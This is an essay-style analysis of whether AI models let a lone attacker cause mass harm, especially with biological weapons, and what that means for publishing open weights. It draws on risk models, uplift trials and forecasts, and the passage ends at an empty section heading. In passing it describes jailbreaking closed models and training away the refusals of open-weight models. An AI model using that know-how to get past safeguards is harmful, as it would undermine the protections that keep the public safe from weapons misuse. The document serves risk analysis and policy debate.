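# Whether AI lets one person cause mass harm, and what that means for releasing model weights

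## The argument and its terms

Several AI developers, including Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publish models that anyone can download and run. Critics argue that a capable enough model could let one malicious person kill or do damage on a scale that once required a state or an organised group, so developers should not publish such models. This argument combines three questions that need different evidence: whether AI helps people do harm at all, whether it especially helps people who act alone, and whether publishing a model adds to the harm that other models and tools already allow.

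### Terms

The models in question are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts during training and that store what the model has learned. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model because its developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and change it. Anthropic, an American developer, keeps the weights of its Claude models private and offers them only through a service, so they are called closed models. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper, saying that some companies control all your dealings with the helper and others let you take it home. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On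 the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, likewise call a model open once its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the code and the training data private.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse all help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a further safeguard, a classifier that detects and blocks answers bearing on bioweapons and adds close to 5 per cent to the cost of running some models. Developers of closed models can also monitor for misuse and ban users. According to CBS News, Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts whose holders used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model keeps its trained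 refusals, but anyone with the weights can train them away. The classifier, monitoring and bans remain on the developer's servers and don't apply to copies run elsewhere.

A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without the direction or material help of a group. The definition includes Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, but not Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Mass harm means many deaths, or comparable damage, from one attack. Here "many" ranges from the 14 people killed in the Tokyo attack to the millions that some authors discussed below have in mind.

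Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other tools available, usually the internet. Suppose that 100 untrained people try a laboratory procedure with a search engine and five succeed, while ten of another 100 succeed with a search engine and a model. The model has doubled the success rate, and this improvement is novice uplift. Expert uplift is the same measure for people already trained in the field. A model that sped up virologists but did little to help beginners would raise more concern about laboratories and state programmes than about people acting alone.

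Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, an open model that repeats biology from Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk. Open image models do add risk, because users have adapted them to make sexual pictures of specific people, which was much harder for non-experts with older software. Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. The same open model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but very little compared with a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail.

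### The five premises

With these terms in place the argument looks like this:

1. Some individuals want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of skill is a main reason why they fail.
3. Capable AI supplies that skill.
4. A developer can withhold this help from the users of a closed model, and cannot withhold it from the users of an open-weight model.
5. The harm that open release adds outweighs the benefits of openness.

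Therefore developers should not publish the weights of models above some level of capability.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Court files, manifestos and records of foiled plots are evidence of whether people want to cause mass harm. They are also evidence of the role of skill if they show why each plot failed. Controlled trials, in which one group works with a model and another without, can test whether AI supplies the skill. Trials in a wet lab, where people handle living material and liquids, are better evidence than written tests, because a person can know the right answer and still ruin the experiment. Premise 4 needs technical tests of how well safeguards hold on closed models and of the tamper resistance of open ones, meaning how much effort it takes to remove a published model's safeguards or restore knowledge that the developer left out. Premise 5 needs an estimate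 of marginal risk, an estimate of benefits, and a way to weigh them. Kapoor and colleagues count innovation, scientific research, transparency, competition and a wider say over how models behave among the benefits, and they acknowledge that their framework does not include a way to weigh these against the risk.

The first three premises can all be true and the conclusion still false, because none of them concerns releasing weights. If they are true, they give Anthropic as much reason to run a classifier on Claude as they give Moonshot to withhold its weights. The premises may also hold mainly for trained experts and organised groups, if AI helps them far more than it helps beginners. There may then still be a case for restricting AI, but it would not be a case about lone actors.

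Premise 4 introduces the publication of weights. Once weights are public, anyone can alter the model, run it on private machines where the developer cannot monitor it, and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall. This supports the argument, but the premise as worded is too strong, because closed models can also give dangerous help. Amodei grants that users can "jailbreak" any model, meaning they can get past its safeguards by how they word their requests. A more defensible premise is that the developer of a closed model can withhold dangerous help more reliably and can repair a safeguard after it fails. Even these advantages achieve little when an equally capable open model is already available, because a person refused by one company can download the other's model.

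Even if the comparative version holds, the benefits of openness may outweigh its risks. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter about open weights. CBS News reports that the letter acknowledged "real and distinct risks" in them and urged policymakers not to prohibit them. The signatories could accept the first four premises and reject only the fifth. Amodei replied to the letter within days in a post disputing that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

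### Where the argument comes from

The worry that technology could let individuals cause mass harm is older than language models. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a book about it, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* summarised his message as a shift from two superpowers able to destroy civilisation to "any disaffected teenager" able to wreak havoc. Around the same time, Times Higher Education reported his forecast that ordinary individuals would hold power comparable to that of nuclear-armed states within 20 to 25 years, which would mean sometime around 2023 to 2028.

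Rees (2019) argues in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* that regulating atomic bombs is feasible because nobody can build one without large, special-purpose facilities, whereas biotechnology needs only small equipment that also has innocent uses. He warns that "the global village will have its village idiots, and they'll have global range." In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On the Future by Rees*, he recalls that in 2003 he gave even odds to a biological error or attack killing a million people by 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017. In December 2024, Ridley (2024) could not yet name the winner because the origin of Covid-19 was still in dispute. The bet covers laboratory accidents as well as terrorism, so neither result would be evidence about lone attackers.

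The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the worry more precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and asks whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, physics allows anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Many cities would be destroyed, because any large population contains a few people who would use such a bomb out of hatred, for extortion, under a delusion, or just to see what happens. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

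In his account, the more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He counts as devastation only the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He leaves open whether our world is vulnerable in this sense, but finds it unreasonable to be confident that it is not. As one partial remedy, he suggests that a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Closed AI models are a similar arrangement, in which developers let people use a model without releasing its weights.

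A simple calculation shows how a large population raises the risk. Suppose that *n* people wish to cause mass harm, that each makes an attempt in a given year with probability *p*, and that an attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If they act independently, the chance of at least one success that year is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. With 1,000 people, each with one chance in 1,000 of trying, the yearly chance would be about 63 per cent if success were certain, as with the glass and the battery. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, it is about 1 per cent, and a model that triples the success rate raises it to about 3 per cent. Over ten years, the chance is roughly 10 per cent without the model and 26 per cent with it. These inputs are invented, and real killers copy one another, so independence is doubtful. Even so, whether a threefold uplift is alarming or negligible clearly depends on the success rate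 it multiplies and on how many people try.

By 2023 researchers had connected this worry with the release of model weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) among the works arguing that widely available weights would help malicious actors. The best-known statement of the first three premises came later, in Amodei's essay of January 2026. He argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague is probably a disciplined molecular biologist with a career to lose, while a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot do much more. AI would break the correlation, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He fears that a model would guide an untrained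 person through a process interactively over weeks or months, helping to fix whatever went wrong, much as technical support does with a computer. He is concerned with attacks that could kill millions, and he concentrates on biology because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to conflict with the negative correlation Amodei proposes between ability and motive. He attributes this to a selection effect. When a successful attack is hard to carry out, only able people succeed, so successful attackers will be able whatever the correlation in the wider population. That seems right, but it also means that the record of successful attackers cannot confirm the correlation he proposes.

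Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic was measuring its own products and sells closed models, so independent trials carry particular weight here. His remedies are guardrails at the companies, government rules that begin with transparency, and better defences against disease. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought these remedies were a better reason to read the essay than its warnings. They do not include a ban on publishing weights, and getting from Amodei's account of lone attackers to such a ban requires adding premises 4 and 5.

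### The opposing view

Opponents reply that information was never the main obstacle and that very few people intend to cause mass harm. Even with written instructions for each step, an attacker still has to obtain materials, do delicate work by hand, avoid detection and deliver the weapon. Aum Shinrikyo made its nerve agent but botched the release. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says the cult had not worked out where or how to release it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks and that stronger interventions might be possible at later stages.

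As for intent, Manheim thinks the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Biological skill has spread for decades without a corresponding rise in attacks. The economist Robin Hanson made a broader complaint in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, when Bostrom's paper first circulated. He wrote that many people say small groups and individuals are becoming able to do more damage, but that he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, germs, computers or anything else.

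The point about information is weaker now that people can ask a chatbot instead of working through a list of search results. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is a stark change from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". A model that can troubleshoot a procedure or plan logistics also offers more than information, so it might help an attacker avoid a failure like the one in Tokyo.

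The point about intent is harder to answer. Amodei calls the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors would do the "best objection" to his view. A biological attack may infect the attacker, it does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it takes months of patience that most of them lack. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown such patience, and that it takes only one attacker with both the means and the wish to kill as many people as possible. Still, he thinks attacks probably won't come the instant they become widely possible.

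The figure for doctorates describes people who have the skill, but Amodei expects the danger to come from people who lack it. We therefore cannot use it to estimate how often unskilled people would turn to biology if it became easy. A better guide is what people with the motive but little skill have done with the means of killing already available to them.

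## Why mass killing by one person is rare, and how AI could change the odds

### What lone attackers have done without AI

People who set out alone to kill strangers have mostly used ordinary means such as guns, vehicles and fire. In July 2011 a Norwegian far-right extremist killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then 69 at a youth camp on Utøya, almost all of them with guns. In 2016 a man drove a rented lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86. In October 2017 a gunman firing from a hotel window in Las Vegas killed 60 people at a concert, counting two who died of their wounds years later. Writers usually cite these three attacks, but others have killed more. An arsonist who set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003 killed 192 people, and the co-pilot who flew a Germanwings airliner into the French Alps in 2015 killed the 149 others on board.

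One person without AI can already kill dozens of people, and occasionally close to 200. None of these men needed rare technical skill except the co-pilot, who was in the cockpit because it was his job. The Norwegian case is the most instructive because the attacker used a difficult method and an easy one on the same day. He had spent months on the bomb, but he killed more than eight times as many people with his guns. The number of deaths also depends on luck. In Daegu, many of the victims were on a second train that pulled in beside the burning one.

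Attacks with more exotic weapons have killed fewer. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the sender had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and the knowledge to use it. The FBI concluded that he was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for decades at an American army laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, an attack that killed five people took one of the country's few specialists and a government laboratory. He may have been able to kill more, though. Some of the letters told the recipient to take penicillin, which suggests he wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible.

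Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and its own premises. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites estimates that the cult was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It failed several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, then gave up and made sarin, the nerve agent it released in Tokyo. The attack killed 14 people and severely injured about 50. Transformer suggests that a competent release could have killed hundreds and potentially thousands. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000, also adjusted for inflation, on the 11 September 2001 plot, which killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners. Both were organisations, so they are only indirect evidence about lone actors, but someone working alone would face Aum's technical problems without its money or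 staff.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major reasons attacks fail, and argues that better access to information can overcome both, especially for lone attackers and small cells. It compares the Boston Marathon bombing (five dead) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168 dead), and the San Bernardino shooting (14 dead) with the 2015 Paris attacks (130 dead). It warns that if AI made attacks like the first in each pair as deadly as the second, the cumulative effect would be devastating. The Oklahoma City comparison has some force, since very small groups carried out both bombings. The Paris comparison is weaker because the attacks differed in manpower, which a chatbot can't supply even if it improves the plan. Two people carried out the San Bernardino shooting, while Islamic State sent several teams of attackers to Paris.

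### Intent, skill, materials, time and secrecy

Very few people want to kill on this scale, and even fewer both want to and could do it with biology. Righetti estimates that among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, about 0.3 in a million would try to make a virus as a weapon in any given year. This is a guess informed by case studies and expert opinion, and he rates the evidence for it as low. Still, it illustrates how rare the combination of motive and ability must be to fit the historical record.

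Skill depends on both information and practice. Tacit knowledge is what a person learns by repeatedly doing a task beside someone who already knows how. A published laboratory method may leave out details that its authors take for granted. It often needs adjusting to local conditions, and someone without experience may not be able to tell why it has failed. Steady hands and sterile habits also take practice. Righetti found that experts disagree about how hard these skills would be for a science graduate to acquire, and he concludes that it is hard but not impossible.

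Equipment and materials are less of an obstacle than they might seem. Righetti cites estimates that the equipment needed to make a pathogen costs $10,000 to $100,000, which by his count about 220 million people worldwide could afford. Some suppliers check orders for dangerous material, which he rates as an obstacle of medium difficulty.

Time rules out more people than money does. Drawing on terrorism cases and a survey of experts and forecasters, Righetti estimates that of every 100 would-be attackers who work at a biological weapon for a month, about 32 would still be working after three months, 16 after six, eight after a year and four after two years. Roughly half drop out each time the required effort doubles. Because there is so little data on bioterrorists, he checked this pattern against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. AI that helps only the most patient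 attackers would therefore make little difference. To raise the overall success rate much, it would have to help people who would otherwise give up within three to six months.

Throughout that time the attacker has to avoid notice. Buying materials and doing laboratory work leave traces, and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, explains that intelligence services have traditionally watched for them. An attacker using AI still has to do both. But a person can now do the early learning with a chatbot instead of through specialist literature or contacts in laboratories, so that part of the work may become harder to detect. GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* likewise separates two ways future AI might help people plotting to use explosives: it might increase their skill, or it might make them harder to detect. Plotters who can ask a model have less reason to ask other people, which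 is one of the ways they give themselves away.

A rifle or a rented lorry removes nearly all of these obstacles except intent, which is the simplest explanation for why attackers prefer them. According to Righetti, the most common explanation in the literature for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. He suggests that people abandon biological weapons because easier methods, such as conventional explosives, are available. He also uses a dataset of lone-actor terrorists, mostly shooters and bombers, compiled by the criminologist Paul Gill and colleagues. Most of these people would not have finished a year of laboratory work. In Righetti's reading, about half prepared on the scale of firearms training for the attack, and only about a quarter went as far as something like raising money for it.

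So intent and skill are linked obstacles. A person's choice of weapon depends on what he thinks he can manage, and if AI changed that estimate, it could change what he attempts as well as whether he succeeds.

### Expected harm

The obstacles can be put into a single calculation:

expected harm per year = people who would try × attempts per person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

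*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors. It calculates an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps and multiplying together the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. "Expected" harm is an average over many possible years, most of which may pass without any harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make ten attempts a year and that each attempt has five stages, each with a 0.3 probability of success. The chance of getting through all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, so the expected number of successes is 0.024 a year, or about one every 41 years. If AI triples the probability of success at two of the stages, to 0.9, the chance of getting through all five becomes 0.9² × 0.3³, or about 0.022. The expected number of successes is then 0.22 a year, or about one every four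 and a half years, which is nine times the original rate.

Smaller gains also compound if they come at every stage. An assistant that raised the chance of success at each of the five stages from 0.3 to 0.45 would multiply the overall chance by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The improvement at any one stage would not look dramatic, since the attacker would still fail there more often than not.

Expected harm doubles if the number of attempts doubles or if each successful attack kills twice as many people. The probability of success, however, cannot rise above 1, and the strongest technical objection to the argument about lone attackers is based on this limit.

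### The bottleneck objection

If help raises the probability of completing a stage from *p* to *q*, it multiplies the chance of overall success by *q*/*p*. Since *q* is at most 1, even perfect help multiplies that chance by no more than 1/*p*, which is about 3.3 for a stage with a 0.3 chance of success and about 1.1 for a stage with a 0.9 chance. If a stage succeeds one time in 100, perfect help with it would make overall success 100 times as likely. Without that help, 99 out of 100 attackers who reached the stage would still fail there, however much help they had with the other stages.

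Suppose two attackers have the same overall chance of success, about one in 400. The first has a 0.3 chance of passing each of five stages. The second has a 0.9 chance at each of four stages but only a 0.0037 chance at the other. AI that made four stages certain would make the first attacker 123 times as likely to succeed, but the second only 1.5 times as likely if those were his four easy stages. Before AI, both fail equally often, so we can't learn which one real attackers resemble by counting failed attacks. We need to know at which stage the attempts failed.

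The bottleneck objection is that biological attackers resemble the second man, and that AI helps with the wrong stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives it some support. The paper divides a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and describes information as the main barrier only in the planning stage. It describes the main barriers at the other stages as physical, institutional or a matter of tacit knowledge. It points out that even a great deal of help with information may not raise the chance of success by much as long as the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed.

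They also argue that this reasoning can mislead, because an attacker may have several ways through a stage and needs only one to work. If he has two independent routes, each with a 0.3 chance of working, his chance of passing the stage is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. Anterola and colleagues believe that the acquisition and delivery stages of a biological attack both have several such routes. Assigning either stage a single small probability would therefore understate the attacker's chance of passing it.

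Righetti's interviews also count against the objection. Many of the experts said that no single hard step blocks every attempt today, and that removing any one of them would not make success certain. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If they are right, the attacker is closer to the first man in the comparison, and AI that helps at several stages at once could matter a great deal.

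The answer then depends on how much AI helps with hands-on work. A model cannot hold a pipette, but it may be able to look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which is a large part of what an apprentice gets from a supervisor. Anterola and colleagues report that existing tests of AI mostly measure the planning stage and some of the knowledge needed later, and that researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps someone prepare an agent for use or deliver it. The objection's arithmetic is correct, but the stages it claims AI doesn't affect are the ones researchers have tested least.

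### Skilled attackers and repeated tries

The probabilities of completing each stage can be multiplied together only if each one is measured among people who completed the earlier stages. Averages across people of varying ability give the wrong answer, because someone who is good at one stage is probably good at the next.

Suppose that one attacker in ten is competent and has a 0.9 chance of passing each of the same five stages, while the other nine each have a chance of about 0.23. The group's average chance at each stage is still 0.3. But a competent attacker gets through all five stages 59 per cent of the time, so the group's average chance of success is about 6 per cent, some 25 times the 0.00243 from the simple calculation. Competent attackers account for 99 per cent of the successes.

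This makes the baseline risk higher than the simple model suggests, and can also make AI less important. If AI raised everybody's chance of success at two stages to 0.9, competent people would gain nothing because they already have that chance, and incompetent people would gain a lot but still mostly fail. The group's success rate would rise by about 14 per cent, whereas the same help multiplied it by nine in the simple model. If AI brought everyone up to the competent level at all five stages, the rate would be multiplied by ten. A little help for beginners may therefore hardly change the total, while enough to make them competent would change it greatly.

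Anterola and colleagues deal with the problem in biology by making the stage probabilities depend on the type of attacker, from a novice with basic science up to a state programme, but their cyber model does not do this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges a related gap in its risk models, which count each step as either a success or a failure and so leave out how partial success at one step can make a later one easier or harder.

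Attackers can also try again, which in theory can make up for a lack of skill. If the man with a 0.3 chance at each of five stages could attempt each stage three times, and the tries were independent, his chance at each would rise to 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. His chance of completing all five would be 12 per cent, about 50 times what it was with one try at each.

Each try takes time and money and gives the police another chance to notice. Some stages allow only one try, since an attacker whose release fails has usually revealed himself. Tries are also seldom independent, because someone who doesn't understand why an experiment failed is likely to fail the same way again, as Aum apparently did with its biological agents. Good advice on what went wrong could therefore help more than the initial instructions, because it would make later tries better than the first. Amodei had this kind of help in mind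 when he compared a model to technical support.

### Who attempts, and who copies them

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of attempts, but AI could also change that number. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates it "likely or probable" (55 to 75 per cent) that AI-assisted planning will increase the rate of attempts at catastrophic terrorism, and equally likely that it will increase their rate of success. It rates greater severity a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50 per cent). These terms and ranges are standard in British intelligence assessments. The paper gives its ratings moderate confidence, and they are based on judgement rather than measurement.

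AI could also increase the number of people who want to commit mass killings. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, lists propaganda among the main concerns about terrorists' use of generative AI. Groups could produce more propaganda, target it better and evade moderation, and so recruit and radicalise more people. The bottleneck objection doesn't apply here, because the 1/*p* limit applies only to the chance of success, not to the number of people who try.

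Righetti's estimates show how ability and attempts interact. He considers a scenario in which a lone attacker engineers a virus that causes an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths. He counts a group of up to five people as a "lone wolf" if they act without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. He compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI enables another ten in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps plan the attack.

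| People with enough money to try | Number worldwide | Able to make the virus in a laboratory, without and with AI | Would try in a given year, per million, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% and 40% | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% and 11% | 0.03 and 0.06 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% and 1% | 0.01 and 0.02 |

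Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could cause an epidemic without AI and 981,000 could with it, after allowing for those whom the authorities would stop or who would fail outside ideal conditions. In his estimate, this elevenfold increase raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, mainly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks are much less likely to try.

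In Righetti's table, a biologist is ten times as likely as a science graduate to attempt this kind of attack, which seems to contradict Amodei's view that ability and murderous intent rarely go together. The two are compatible if people mostly attempt what they believe they can do. An angry man with no training buys a gun, but he might attempt this kind of attack instead if he thought AI could guide him through it. This is presumably why, in the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for both groups of non-specialists but leaves the biologists' rate unchanged.

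Switching from guns to biology would not always increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose a man who would have killed ten people with a rifle tries to make a biological weapon instead, because AI has led him to think he could kill more. If his chance of success is 0.00243, the switch raises the expected toll only if a successful attack would kill more than about 4,100 people. With the help in the invented example, which raised his chance to 0.022, the threshold is about 460. An overconfident attacker who spends a year failing at biology does less harm than one who succeeds with a rifle. But if the weapon could kill tens of thousands, the switch would raise the expected toll even at the lower chance of success.

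Imitation also increases the number of attempts. The man who shot dead 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 named the Utøya killer as an inspiration. If each attack prompts an average of *m* further attacks, with *m* below 1, then one attack leads to a total of 1/(1 − *m*), including the original. That is two attacks if *m* is 0.5 and five if *m* is 0.8. A first successful attack with AI might also show others that the method works, and so raise both the number and the quality of attempts. A run of failures would likewise discourage people, and so far lone biological attacks have given imitators little to copy.

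### Why pandemics dominate the average

Harm per successful attack is distributed very unevenly, in a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 successful attacks kill ten people each and the other kills a million. The average is then about 10,000 deaths per attack, and the worst attack accounts for 99.9 per cent of all deaths. Someone who had seen only the first 50 attacks would probably have seen none that killed more than ten people, and would underestimate the average by a factor of 1,000.

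A gun or a lorry can hurt only the people near it, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A contagious virus can go on killing after the attacker has stopped or died, so almost all of the expected harm from lone attackers may come from this kind of attack, which has never happened. Righetti estimates that an epidemic started this way would kill about 2.5 million people, with a 90 per cent range of 100,000 to 10 million. Combined with his yearly probabilities, this gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. The central figures do not multiply exactly because they summarise simulated distributions. If AI or other tools also helped attackers find new and more dangerous viruses, he thinks expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

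Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were a little lower, putting the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it, and expected deaths at 2,000 without AI and 8,000 with it. Because they were reviewing his model, their estimates are less independent than ones made from scratch. The figures are also very uncertain, with Righetti's 90 per cent range for expected deaths with AI running from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year. All these figures assume that nobody responds to the new AI capability with further safeguards or defences.

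The absence of such attacks so far does little to narrow this range. If the risk were a constant 1.05 per cent a year, Righetti's figure with AI, the chance of 25 years without an epidemic would still be about 77 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it would be 7 per cent. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. We can infer that the yearly risk was probably not 10 per cent, but not whether it was one in 100 or one in 700. The dispute is about a sevenfold increase of that kind.

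Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for judging future risks only by past experience. They borrow a method from insurers, who estimate how often disasters happen separately from how much damage each one does. When there is no relevant disaster on record, they would have one team write detailed scenarios and a second, independent team assign probabilities and losses to them. They argue that this can restrain excessive alarm as well as complacency, because an implausible story tends to lose credibility when someone has to spell out its steps. In the disagreement over lone attackers, the method would make both sides identify which step they disagree about, though it would not settle the disagreement.

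Deaths from attacks are heavy-tailed, so rare, extreme attacks could account for most of the expected harm. Even a sceptic who accepts the whole historical record will estimate a large expected harm if he grants a small chance of millions of deaths. That estimate comes almost entirely from the small chance, which is hard to test because nobody has observed an attack on that scale. The attack in Nice, which killed 86 people, and the anthrax letters, which killed five, provide little evidence about how likely such an attack is.

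### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions about AI. Its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely respondents thought it was that an "AI-driven event" would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. Assuming such an event would happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 per cent chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2031.

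The question counts accidents as well as attacks, so these figures are not forecasts about lone attackers. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and people deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. Some of the cyberattacks could be the work of one person, but the summary does not separate those from attacks by states and gangs. Fifty deaths is also a low threshold for this debate, since the Las Vegas gunman killed more people than that in about ten minutes of shooting.

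The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. These forecasts again cover all AI-related catastrophes of this scale, not only attacks by one person.

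Righetti's reviewers estimate a 0.6 per cent chance each year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker if AI reaches the level he describes. If that happened in 2027 and nobody strengthened the defences, the chance of at least one such epidemic by the end of 2050 would be about 13 per cent. Righetti cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, that checking predictions of rare events like bioterrorism against the past reveals little about how good they are. His assumption that AI enables ten more science graduates in every 100 to make a virus is easier to check, because trials with volunteers and harmless materials can measure gains of that sort.

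## Trials of AI help with biology

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The control group uses only the internet, and the other group also uses AI models. Random assignment tends to spread the more skilled and motivated volunteers evenly between the groups. If volunteers chose for themselves, those people might be more likely to choose AI. Before starting, the researchers also name a primary endpoint, the result by which they will judge the trial, such as the share of volunteers who finish a set of tasks within a time limit. Otherwise, they could search dozens of results afterwards and report a difference that arose by chance.

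A model's score on a biology test does not measure uplift, because the test has no users and no control group. The model may only be repeating what a person could have found with a search engine. Experts also write the questions and know which details to include, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, tell a good answer from a bad one, and then do the work by hand. But a test score can also understate the help available, since a person can go back to a model for weeks or check one model against another.

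### Studies of planning

The early trials tested planning and involved no laboratory work. In a study published in January 2024 by RAND, an American think-tank, teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Also in January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

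Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial on an unreleased frontier model. It covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon and had 527 volunteers, about 140 of them in the biological part. The volunteers had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. They planned on behalf of an invented lone attacker who had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties, so the trial fits the lone-actor argument unusually well. Some used the model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones were made using the model.

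The trial found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, not biological ones, and a repeat test no longer found it after Amazon added safeguards. The trial set a high bar, counting an improvement only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. A modest improvement in biological plans, or one that helped only people starting from scratch, would not have counted. On average, the experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans about a 7 per cent chance of delivering the weapon and under a 3 per cent chance of causing mass casualties. These figures are the experts' opinions, since nobody carried out the plans.

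### The Active Site trial

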